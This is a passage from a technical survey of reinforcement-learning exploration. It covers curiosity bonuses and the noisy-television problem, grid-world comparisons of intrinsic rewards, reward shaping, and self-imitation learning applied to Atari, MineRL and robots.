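They also tested the method on simulated robots that learn from camera images. In three tasks, a hand with 24 joints opens a door, hammers in a nail or moves a ball to a target. In the fourth, a four-legged robot crosses a large maze. "Frames to first success" is the median over 100 searches.

| Task | Frames to first success | Success rate of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
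| Hammer | 24,000 | 100.0% |
| Door | 224,000 | 98.1% |
| Moving a ball | 70,000 | 95.2% |
| Maze | 8.5 million | 96.1% |

Mhammedi and Cohan describe these as sparse-reward tasks, and the policies trained only on a reward for success. But during the search, the hand earned 1 point for first touching the handle, hammer or ball, and losing contact counted as a death. This milestone reward removes a large part of the exploration problem, since a hand moving at random may take a long time to touch anything. The maze had no such reward and took far longer, although the program counted a robot that had flipped over as dead.

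Restoring an earlier state is trivial for a language model, whose state is just the text so far. Other researchers already use this to run groups of partial answers, copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Usually a trained model scores them. Mhammedi and Cohan suggest using uncertainty as the score instead.

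## When curiosity bonuses mislead: the noisy television and grid-world tests

An agent without rewards stays near its starting point because its random moves cancel out. An agent with a curiosity bonus can get stuck in an equally small area because it has found something there that it can never learn to predict, and training has taught it to stay. The standard example is a television showing random static. Researchers have built versions of it to measure how much it hinders agents and to test remedies. Others have compared bonuses in grid worlds small enough to show where the agents go.

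### A television in the alcove

Suppose the alcove of the small maze contains a television whose screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The agent predicts what it will see next, and its bonus is the squared error of that prediction. It soon learns what each move in the corridor does, so the bonus there falls to zero. For the television, the best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 every time, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches.

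With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes to the alcove and stays there earns a total bonus of 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 2.25, compared with a return of 0.729 for walking to the goal. Multiplying the bonus by a small weight helps only if the weight is below about 0.32, or below about 0.04 with γ = 0.99 and no time limit.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The agent may have seen few similar situations, the outcome may be random, the network may lack the information or capacity it needs, or training may have failed to find a good fit. Only the lack of experience is a reason to explore. A prediction-error bonus rewards both epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to randomness.

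In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and co-authors put a television in a maze and gave the agent a button that switched it to a random channel. The television distracted the agent from exploring.

The ICM and RND only partly avoid this problem. The ICM's features should leave out anything that doesn't help identify the agent's action, such as a television that runs by itself. But if the agent holds the remote control, a sudden change of picture is the best evidence that it pressed the button, so the features probably keep some of the picture.

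RND's target is fixed for a given screen, but the screens can be random. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) points out that RND receives a new random picture on each visit to the television, so its input keeps looking novel. A screen of 100 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰. The agent will almost certainly never see the same one twice, so an exact count of earlier visits would also be zero for each picture.

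### Rewarding progress instead of error

One remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) presents the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), which trains a network to predict both the next observation and the typical error of that prediction. The bonus is the actual error minus the predicted error, which for the television in the alcove is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In a grid world where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random numbers, an ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer states than it did without the noise, while AMA was almost unaffected.

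Another remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting, since nobody gets better at predicting static. The idea is decades old, but Burda and colleagues passed over it in 2018 because the existing versions took too much computation. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, present a cheaper one called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A model predicts the next observation, and the program updates it at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns how large the errors of the previous version were on average in each situation. The bonus is

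bonus = g(o, a) − log E,

where E is the current model's mean squared error on what the agent has just seen, and g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the logarithm of the previous version's error for the same observation and action.

If an update cuts the error for a move in the corridor from 0.36 to 0.04, the bonus is log 0.36 − log 0.04 = log 9, or about 2.2. The television's error stays at 0.25, so its bonus is log 0.25 − log 0.25 = 0. Once the agent has learned the corridor, the error there stops falling and the bonus is also zero. Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends only on proportional improvement, so cutting an error from 0.0036 to 0.0004 also gives 2.2.

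Without the error model, the program could reward the agent for how much each new observation improves the prediction of that same observation, but the agent could then earn rewards forever by watching television. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 and the screen turns white. Training moves the prediction to 0.6, and the error for a white screen falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Then the screen turns black, training moves the prediction back to 0.5, and the error for a black screen falls from 0.36 to 0.25. Both steps earn a reward, although the model ends where it began. *Curiosity-Critic* reports that an agent with this kind of one-step reward can do worse than one that moves at random.

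Hou and colleagues also connect their bonus to information gain, or how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its environment. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero when the gain is zero. This lower bound doesn't establish that the bonus rises and falls with information gain, as they describe it, because an observation with a larger bonus may still be less informative.

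### Exploring with and without noise

Hou and colleagues compared seven bonuses on a version of the task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control works like the remote. When the agent uses it, the car freezes and the agent sees random numbers.

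| Method | What it rewards | Bins visited without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | Being many steps from anything seen in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | A learned measure of distance between states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | Error in copying a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
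| AMA | Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The ICM was nearly the best explorer without noise and the worst with it, which fits the argument about the remote control. AMA lost more than half its coverage when noise was added, although noise had hardly affected it in its inventors' own test. The ensemble held up fairly well, probably because models trained on pure noise all learn to predict the same average, so their predictions no longer differ.

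LPM's exploration dropped the least when noise was added, but four other methods explored more without noise. With noise, LPM's lead over the ensemble is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

A second test used a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. LPM explored most when one wall showed static (1,434 places) and when the agent's view changed to a random photograph whenever it stood idle (1,340). Hou and colleagues write that LPM explored most in every condition, but their figures contradict this for the maze without noise, where EDT reached 1,276 places and LPM's reported average over all conditions implies about 1,269. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND took more than twice as long.

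*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) uses a bonus based on learned features of how states follow one another in time. Its agent covered all of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. But the test compares the agent's coverage only with the maximum possible, so it doesn't show whether the noisy region would have trapped an ordinary curious agent.

### Inspecting a machine or watching its display

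The results of these tests depend on how well each agent learned. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) instead examines what an agent would do if it maximized its bonus perfectly. Its example is a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose permanently between two modes. Inspect mode reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing by watching. It can hear the alarm in either mode.

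Viteri and colleagues consider one way of acting better than another if an agent that acts the first way could use what it has seen to fake the experience of acting the second way, but not the reverse. An agent that inspected can fake the display by making up colours at random. An agent that played can't fake the answer about the alarm, because after any period of silence the alarm might still ring later. In the worst case it can only guess at random, so inspecting is strictly better.

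We can make the comparison in bits. An event of probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. The alarm has a ½ probability of never ringing. If it does ring, it rings at the first opportunity with probability ½, at the second with probability ¼, and so on. The table gives the resulting expected surprise.

| | First observation | All later alarm signals together | Each later display signal |
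|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise when inspecting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Surprise when playing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Information gained by inspecting | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gained by playing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that earns a bonus for surprise gets 3 bits in total if it inspects. If it plays, it gets 4 bits plus one more bit for every display signal, without end, so it always chooses to play. A count-based bonus leads to the same choice over any period of 64 or more observations, because the live display keeps producing several symbols while the dark one repeats a single symbol. Rewarding the agent for its influence over what it sees next also favours playing, since the buttons change the digits.

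The total information gain is 2 bits either way, but inspecting provides one bit immediately, so any discounting makes inspecting the better choice. With no discounting and no time limit, the two choices tie.

Rewarding an agent for how far its beliefs move can also lead it to learn less. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. Suppose the bonus is the total absolute change in the probabilities the agent assigns to the 16 possibilities. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, for a total of 3, so the agent prefers to learn less. If the bonus is information gain instead, learning all four earns 4 bits and learning three earns 3, so the agent prefers to learn all four.

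These results support rewarding information gain, which LPM tries to approximate, over surprise or novelty. But the results concern perfect maximizers in environments designed to show differences between the bonuses, and Viteri and colleagues didn't train any agents. An agent in training may also learn from many attempts, including ones in which it chose the other mode.

### Four bonuses in the same grid worlds

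A bonus can fail even without a noisy television, because the agent sees too much irrelevant detail. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) compared four bonuses in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that reward the agent only for finishing the task. They added each bonus to the same PPO agent and trained it for 40 million frames, with five runs per combination. The agent saw a small area around itself either as symbols, with three numbers per tile, or as a 56-by-56-pixel image.

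The first three bonuses were based on visit counts, the ICM and the entropy of the policy. The fourth, DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), rewards the agent for learning ten skills that a second network can tell apart by the states they visit. Because this reward conflicts with doing a task, Kayal and colleagues trained the skills for 25 million frames before introducing the task reward.

In the DoorKey task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The table gives the average number of frames before the agent earned its first and third rewards, excluding DIAYN's pretraining. The image version used a smaller map, so the two halves of the table can't be compared.

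| Bonus | Symbols, 16 by 16: first reward | Third reward | Images, 8 by 8: first reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 31,000 | 76,000 |
| Visit counts | 496,000 | 783,000 | 93,000 | 144,000 |
| ICM | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 445,000 | 714,000 |
| Policy entropy | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 27,000 | 125,000 |
| DIAYN | 2,087,000 | 2,517,000 | Never | Never |

When agents observed symbols, counting visits worked best, and it also led to the fastest learning on the other three maps. When they observed images, agents with a count bonus took three times as long to find the first reward as agents with no bonus, and agents with the ICM took 14 times as long. To count images, Kayal and colleagues first reduced each one to a short code, which loses details such as whether the agent has the key. They also reused the bonus weights from the symbol version, so better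 tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Finding a reward and learning to return to it are different problems. With symbols, agents with the entropy bonus reached the first reward sooner on average than those with the ICM, but took almost twice as long to reach the third. The entropy bonus rewards an agent for acting randomly, which gives it less incentive to repeat what worked.

The averages are rough because they come from only five runs. On a map with four rooms, agents with the entropy bonus took 2.5 million frames on average to find the goal, compared with 25,000 for agents without a bonus. The standard deviation was 5.5 million, about what one run of 12 million frames and four quick ones would produce. Plain PPO found its first reward within about 25,000 frames on every map except DoorKey, so most of these tasks hardly needed a bonus.

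### A bonus is worth more to an agent that can remember

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested two bonuses that reset every episode. E3B gives a reward at each step, and the reward is larger when the current view is less like earlier views in the episode. NovelD gives a reward only the first time the agent sees something in an episode, and only if it is more novel than what the agent saw just before.

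The invisible-path task requires the agent to remember a whole route. In a second task, an object near the start indicates which way to turn at a distant junction, so the agent must look for the object and remember one fact. Guessing the turn succeeds half the time. The table gives success rates, averaged over ten runs, for agents rewarded only for success.

| Memory network | Invisible path, no bonus | With E3B | Junction, no bonus | With E3B |
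|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

On the invisible path, the bonus more than tripled the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, two recent designs, but did little for the older GRU and LSTM. Exploring reveals the path, but this only helps an agent that can remember it. Even the older networks can remember the one fact needed at the junction, and the bonus got them to look for it. A third task shows the agent a fixed sequence to repeat in reverse. The agent has no control over what it sees there, and the bonuses made almost no difference.

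A bonus can also interfere with a good task reward. When Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agent 0.1 for each step forward along the invisible path, RetNet's success rate rose to 0.75 without a bonus. Adding E3B lowered the rate to 0.61, while with NovelD it was 0.78. They attribute the difference to E3B giving a reward at every step, which competes with the reward for progress.

Either bonus can also offset the small penalty for stepping off the path, and the size of the bonus hardly matters. E3B's typical reward was 2.6 times the penalty and NovelD's only 0.3 times, but GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with either, so a bonus apparently doesn't have to exceed the penalty to get an agent moving.

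### Why a bonus can change the best policy

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy because the agent loses reward when it leaves a high-scoring state. With most curiosity bonuses, the agent keeps the reward for reaching a new place even after it leaves. The bonus also depends on where the agent has been before, so it isn't the difference between two states' fixed scores. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither E3B nor NovelD is potential-based, so either could change the best policy.

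In a version of the small maze without the television, the agent gets a bonus b for each cell it enters for the first time in an episode, including the alcove. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 0.729 + 2.71b. Looking into the alcove on the way gives 0.590 + 3.285b, which is higher when b is above about 0.24. The bonus is available again in every episode, so even a fully trained agent keeps making the detour.

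A bonus that fades throughout training avoids this, because only the task reward is left at the end. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a persistent bonus can bias the agent away from the best policy. They prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment. A prediction-error bonus has no such guarantee if anything in the environment is random.

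### Taking the bonus back

A designer can also correct a bonus by deducting it later. If the agent earns 0.5 for entering the alcove, the program can subtract 0.5 / 0.9³ = 0.686 three steps later. The two amounts cancel after discounting, so the agent gets no net bonus from the detour. When the episode ends, the program must subtract any bonuses it has not yet deducted. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) pairs bonuses with deductions in this way and works with any bonus.

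In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the bonus as a difference in potential. A state's potential is its distance from an average of recently sampled states, using a learned measure under which two states are close if they lead to similar rewards and next states. They argue that this bonus preserves the best policy. But the potential in their formula also depends on the agent's action, and the standard theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone.

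A more general approach, BAMDP shaping, treats the task as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the state includes the agent's beliefs about its environment as well as its position. The potential Φ can then depend on those beliefs. If Φ is the negative of the agent's uncertainty, an observation that reduces uncertainty raises Φ, and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) rewards learning in a form the theorem allows. This preserves the best policy for an agent that doesn't yet know its environment, and that policy may include some exploring.

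Even if a bonus preserves the best policy in theory, a trained agent may behave differently than it would have without the bonus. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in MiniGrid with bonuses based on visit counts, policy entropy and the ICM, each with and without GRM. They trained ten agents per combination and recorded how much time each agent spent on every tile. They measured divergence by adding up the differences from an agent trained without a bonus. The total is 0 if the two agents spend their time in the same places and 2 if they never visit the same tile.

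| Bonus | DoorKey, 8 by 8 | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Visit counts with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Policy entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Policy entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ICM with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM increased the divergence in seven of the twelve comparisons and reduced it in five. The theory concerns the best policy, not the one an agent has reached when training stops, so these results don't refute it. A high divergence isn't necessarily bad, because the agents without a bonus often took inefficient routes, and in two of the tasks they failed to learn in two runs out of ten. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report how much two agents trained without a bonus differ from each other, so some of the divergence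 may be ordinary variation between runs.

The bonuses did the clearest harm in the four-room map, where every uncorrected bonus lowered the average task reward. Agents with the entropy bonus or the ICM spent much of their early training in and around the first room. Agents with the visit-count bonus left it sooner and scored only slightly below those without a bonus.

On the large DoorKey map, only agents with visit counts learned the task. They did so in four runs out of ten without GRM and six with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Training was probably too short for the others. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues report both 20.48 million and 2 million frames of training, but their settings (1,000 rounds of 128 steps in 16 copies of the game) give about 2 million. In tests by Kayal and colleagues, plain PPO needed more than 3 million frames to reach the goal three times on this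 map.

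## Self-imitation: learning again from the agent's own best episodes

A curiosity bonus can lead an agent to its first reward, but the agent still has to learn to get that reward again. Most policy-gradient methods train on each episode briefly and then discard it, so if one episode in a thousand succeeds, the agent may lose the skill before the next success. *Self-Imitation Learning* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent trained with A2C on Montezuma's Revenge often picked up the key at least once in 100,000 steps but never learned to do so consistently. The paper's method stores the agent's past episodes and keeps training on the parts that went better than expected.

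### The buffer and the loss

When an episode ends, the program stores each step as a state s, an action a and the return R that followed, in a buffer of 100,000 steps. After each ordinary A2C update, it draws four batches of 512 stored steps and adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log π(a | s) · max(R − V(s), 0) + (β / 2) · max(R − V(s), 0)²,

where β is 0.01 in the Atari tests. Reducing the first term makes the stored action more probable, in proportion to how far its return exceeded the current value estimate. Reducing the second raises the value estimate towards that return. If the return was no better than the estimate, both terms are zero and the step has no effect. The program draws steps with a large gap more often, so it doesn't lose a rare success among thousands of ordinary steps.

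Suppose an untrained agent in the small maze chooses each of its four moves with probability 0.25 and has a value estimate of 0 everywhere. By chance, it reaches the goal by way of the alcove, so it passes through cell 2 twice. Going south into the alcove the first time leads to a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and going east the second time leads to a return of 0.9² = 0.81.

If the policy has a score z for each move and gives that move probability e^z / Σe^z, then for the step east, ∇ log π is 0.75 with respect to east's score and −0.25 with respect to each of the others. With a step size of 1, the update multiplies these by the gap of 0.81. East's score rises from 0 to 0.61, the other three fall to −0.20, and the probability of going east rises from 0.25 to 0.43.

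Self-imitation also reinforces the step into the alcove at first. The table shows how the gap, and therefore the size of the update, changes as the value estimate for cell 2 rises. The last row comes from an episode that never reached the goal.

| Stored move from cell 2 | Return | Gap when V = 0 | When V = 0.7 | When V = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0 |
| South, into the alcove | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 | 0 |
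| West, followed by failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the agent expects 0.7, it stops imitating the detour. Once it expects 0.81, it has nothing more to learn from this episode.

Without the clipping at zero, the failed move west would have a gap of −0.7 when V = 0.7, and the agent would learn to avoid it. That would be reasonable for a fresh episode, which reflects what the current policy achieves. But an old episode may have failed because the agent wandered at random afterwards, which is no evidence against the move. A success is better evidence because, in a deterministic environment, the best policy can always do at least as well as a past episode did after the same action. Oh and colleagues use this lower bound to derive their loss from a version of Q-learning that only raises its estimates.

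The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 one time in ten and the value estimate is correctly 0.1. Each win exceeds the estimate by 0.9 and losses are ignored, so self-imitation keeps reinforcing the lever as if it always gave the reward. Only the ordinary updates, which still run alongside self-imitation, counteract this.

Self-imitation changes how the agent uses its experience but leaves the task reward unchanged, so it isn't strictly reward shaping. The agent has no extra reward to exploit, although it may still settle on a poor policy. The loss works with any algorithm that keeps a policy and a value estimate. Researchers have since used it in Minecraft agents, including a success-only baseline for MineCLIP (a reward for matching a sentence), and adapted the idea to language models.

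### One part finds the treasure, the other keeps it

Oh and colleagues tested self-imitation in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and collect a treasure. Plain A2C spent a long time stuck on a policy that opened the door but didn't collect the treasure. A count bonus of β / √N sped up learning, but self-imitation sped it up more, with or without the bonus. Once the self-imitating agent had opened the door by chance, it soon learned to do so regularly, which gave it many more opportunities to find the treasure.

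In a harder version, two apples worth 1 each lie near the start, and the agent has only 50 steps to collect everything. Many agents learned to take only the apples. Only the agent with both the count bonus and self-imitation consistently learned the best policy. The bonus makes the agent reach the treasure more often, and self-imitation lets it learn from those few successes before it goes back to taking only the apples.

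### Results on Atari

The next table gives scores on seven hard-exploration Atari games. Oh and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million frames. The settings they list for the hard games differ from those for their 49-game test only in how strongly the program corrects for drawing some stored steps more often than others. The last column gives the best result among three actor-critic agents with count-based bonuses, taken from earlier papers.

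| Game | A2C | With self-imitation, hard-game settings | With self-imitation, general settings | Best of three agents with count bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6 | 2,500 | 1,100 | 273 |
| Freeway | 0 | 34 | 32 | 33 |
| Hero | 28,008 | 33,069 | 33,157 | 28,000 |
| Private Eye | 211 | 8,684 | 661 | 200 |
| Gravitar | 329 | 2,722 | 1,874 | 1,600 |
| Frostbite | 340 | 6,439 | 6,290 | 5,214 |
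| Venture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |

Self-imitation beats the count bonuses on six of the seven games without rewarding novelty. But on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, its score depends heavily on one minor setting. The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge also overstates self-imitation's advantage. Bellemare and colleagues' DQN variant with pseudo-counts, which isn't an actor-critic agent, scored higher in half as many frames. Their A3C agent roughly matched self-imitation with its general settings when an episode continued after a lost life, as it does in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

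Across the 49 games, self-imitation raised A2C's median score from 96% to 139% of human level and improved its scores on 35 games. Oh and colleagues also trained an agent with the same prioritized buffer but a standard method of learning from old data, and its median was only 47%. That method multiplies each update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If an action had a probability of 0.25 during a lucky episode and has since fallen to 0.01, the update shrinks to 4% of its size. The agent therefore learns little from successes whose actions have become much less likely. Self-imitation doesn't use this ratio, and Oh and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference.

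Adding self-imitation to PPO also helped on three of six simulated robots that had to learn to move with the usual dense reward. When the robots received their accumulated reward only every 20 steps, every agent did worse, but the advantage of self-imitation grew.

### Nothing to imitate

The table shows a zero for Venture because the agent never scored a point during training. Every stored return was therefore 0, and the buffer contained nothing worth copying. A novelty bonus can help in this situation, as RND did for PPO on the same game.

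An agent can also imitate its best exploration instead of its best scores. In *Rank the Episodes*, Zha, Ma and colleagues (2021) present RAPID, which scores each whole episode by

S = w₀ · (task reward) + w₁ · (distinct states / all states visited) + w₂ · (average of 1 / √N),

where N is how often the agent has visited a state during training. It keeps the steps from the highest-scoring episodes and trains the policy to copy them. An agent that paces between two cells for 100 steps scores about 0.02 on the second term, while one that never visits a cell twice scores 1. The program can therefore rank episodes in which nobody has yet earned a reward.

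Zha and colleagues tested RAPID in MiniGrid on maps that change every episode, where the agent must cross several rooms. RAPID did better than Oh and colleagues' self-imitation on every map. Leaving the task reward out of the score barely changed the results on most maps. On a map with twelve large rooms, for example, the best average return fell only from 0.644 to 0.613. On the hardest map, though, it fell from 0.473 to 0.035. Removing the buffer instead cut the best average return to 0.000 on six of eight maps and to below 0.02 on the other two, so good exploration in one episode apparently did little unless the agent could train on it again.

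### Holding on to the wrong success

Self-imitation can also preserve a mediocre policy. On a few Atari games, the agent learned quickly and then got stuck. With self-imitation, the score was 31,309 rather than 57,372 on Star Gunner and 311 rather than 399 on James Bond. Oh and colleagues found that fewer imitation updates, or a smaller weight late in training, fixed the problem, but someone has to notice it and choose the schedule.

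*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this more clearly. In its maze, apples near the start give a reward of 1, gold far away gives 10, and stepping on rocks gives -0.05. PPO with self-imitation settled on collecting the two apples, for an average reward of 2. Its buffer had filled with episodes from the area around the apples, so copying them kept the agent there. PPO with a count bonus averaged 4. It sometimes reached the gold, for a total of about 8.5, but too rarely to learn the route.

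### Imitating many different episodes

Guo and colleagues respond by storing the best route to every distinct place the agent has reached, even if the route has earned nothing. Two places count as the same if the agent's position and the points collected so far are nearly the same. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a destination from the buffer. Sometimes it picks the one with the highest score, and otherwise it favours places the agent has rarely visited, with a probability proportional to 1 / √N. A place with 4 visits is five times as likely as one with 100.
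2. The policy receives the stored route as an input, along with what it currently sees, and tries to follow it. It earns 0.1, plus any points from the task, each time it reaches one of the next few places on the route.
3. After the last place on the route, the agent explores.
4. The program adds any new places to the buffer and replaces old routes with better ones.

The agent also trains by copying the actions in stored routes. Early in training, the program mostly picks rarely visited places, and later it shifts to the highest-scoring ones. In the maze, this agent averaged about 8.5, close to the best possible score.

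Unlike the original method, this one changes the reward. The agent gets 0.1 for following a route and nothing for leaving it, even if it picks up points elsewhere. The task reward still determines which routes the program keeps and which ones the agent finally follows.

On Atari, Guo and colleagues added a count bonus to their method and compared it with PPO given the same bonus, the same information about the explorer's location and the same number of frames (3.2 billion).

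| Game | PPO with count bonus | With imitation of diverse routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 12,338 | 22,616 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 12,446 |
| Venture | 1,817 | 2,011 |

Because both agents have the bonus, the difference is due to the routes. The new agent at first scored less on Montezuma's Revenge because it spent time practising routes that didn't lead to reward. Later it saved enough keys to clear the first level. On Pitfall, most actions lose a few points, so the original self-imitation would have almost nothing to copy, while this method keeps routes with negative scores.

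The program read the explorer's location from the game's memory, which is a substantial hint. Guo and colleagues therefore also tried a learned description of the location on Montezuma's Revenge, and the agent still scored more than 20,000 points. The method closely resembles the later version of Go-Explore that returns to places by playing. That version also used information about the location, and it scored more than four times as much.

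### JueWu-MC: self-imitation for iron ore

The winning entry in the research track of the 2021 MineRL competition also used self-imitation. The rules allowed eight million steps of practice and forbade entrants to script any behaviour (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*). To enforce the ban on scripting, the organizers replaced the action names and inventory with meaningless numbers.

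The entry, *JueWu-MC* by Lin, Li and colleagues (2021) at Tencent, splits the route to a diamond into seven stages. A controller trained on human play uses the inventory to pick the policy for the current stage. The table compares JueWu-MC's success rate at each stage, among episodes that completed the previous stage, with that of SEIHAI, the top-ranked entry of 2020.

| Stage | How JueWu-MC handles it | JueWu-MC | SEIHAI |
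|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Human play and practice | 92% | 64% |
| Wooden pickaxe | Copying human play | 96% | 79% |
| Cobblestone | Learning from human play only | 96% | 78% |
| Furnace | Random choice among three types of action | 87% | 85% |
| Iron ore | Practice with self-imitation | 46% | 23% |
| Iron pickaxe | Random choice among three types of action | 11% | 0% |
| Diamond | Practice with self-imitation | 0% | 0% |

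Lin and colleagues argue that the original loss wastes data because it ignores every step with a below-average return. They instead train a second network, the discriminator, to tell states in successful episodes from states in failed ones. Its output D is near 1 for states typical of success and near 0 for states typical of failure. The agent is trained with PPO and gets an extra reward of 1 for entering a state with D above 0.9 and −1 for entering one with D below 0.1. This extra reward is multiplied by a weight of 0.01.

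This version learns from failures as well as successes, and it changes the reward. The bonus isn't potential-based, so in principle an agent could collect it by lingering where successful episodes tend to pass. This version also needs some successes to train the discriminator. The 0% for diamonds is what we would expect if the agent never had a success, though few episodes got that far.

Multiplying the rates shows that JueWu-MC got iron ore in about 34% of episodes and SEIHAI in about 8%. The four earlier stages, none of which uses self-imitation, account for a factor of 2.2 in this gap, and the iron-ore stage accounts for a factor of 2. JueWu-MC's iron-ore stage uses self-imitation, but it also has a new method of picking out the parts of the image that each action affects. When Lin and colleagues removed one technique at a time, removing self-imitation lowered performance less than removing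 either the image method or the technique for copying human crafting. They note that self-imitation can only help late in the task.

JueWu-MC scored 76.97, compared with 22.97 for the runner-up and 39.55 for SEIHAI. The 2020 competition's original winner scored more than 70 points, but the organizers later disqualified it for breaking the rules.

The same competition had an introductory track without these restrictions. The winner of that track used PPO with 20 hand-designed actions and an elaborate reward for items, and got a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes after 2.5 billion frames. The rate of about 0.1% often quoted for programs before VPT excludes this result. Knowledge of the game and 300 times as much training led to much more progress than self-imitation did under the stricter rules.

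### Recent work with robots

A high return doesn't always mean the agent did the task well. Jia and Chen (2026), in *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, compared self-imitation with plain PPO on 15 MiniGrid tasks with sparse rewards and 15 simulated robot-arm tasks with dense ones. Self-imitation helped in MiniGrid but was weak on the robot tasks. An arm can collect a large dense reward by hovering near a half-finished task, and self-imitation then copies the hovering.

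Jia and Chen's method stores the five fastest successes for each starting arrangement instead of the episodes with the highest return. It also gives a larger reward for finishing quickly. If the fastest success so far took 50 steps and the basic reward is 100, finishing in 50 steps earns 200 and finishing in 100 steps earns 150. On the robot tasks, the success rate during training reached 95%, compared with 89% when the program kept the fast successes but didn't give the fastest ones extra weight. Jia and Chen state that the method doesn't solve initial exploration, so the agent must still find its first success some other way.

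In *Match or Replay*, Chaudhary, Behera and Mondal (2026) found a similar loss of skill in three-dimensional arenas where the agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal. PPO agents sometimes succeeded, but later updates erased what they had learned. Replaying whole successful episodes to PPO, as if the current policy had just produced them, prevented this. In mazes, replaying a stored success about 30% of the time worked well on most maps, but too much imitation led to worse policies.

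When Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the original self-imitation loss to the arenas, it did worse than plain PPO. They blame the sparse reward and the agent's limited view, but these are probably not the cause, because self-imitation helped Jia and Chen's MiniGrid agents, which also had sparse rewards and saw only a small area.

Robots that start from human demonstrations don't have to find a first success on their own. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) describes robots that learned to push blocks around a table from recorded human control, then practised by themselves while a system automatically detected success. Their success rate rose from about 62% to about 87% with only about 3% more episodes. The method uses the robots' own practice in a similar way to the self-imitation of Oh and colleagues, but with a different loss.

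Failed attempts can be useful too. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a pretrained robot policy attempts familiar tasks and is then trained on a mix of these attempts and expert demonstrations. The method discards attempts in which the robot never approaches the right object, but keeps many other failures. These failures widen the range of tasks in the training data and, much like the penalty in VPT, keep the policy from forgetting what it already knows, such as how to follow instructions.

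## MineCLIP: a reward for matching a sentence

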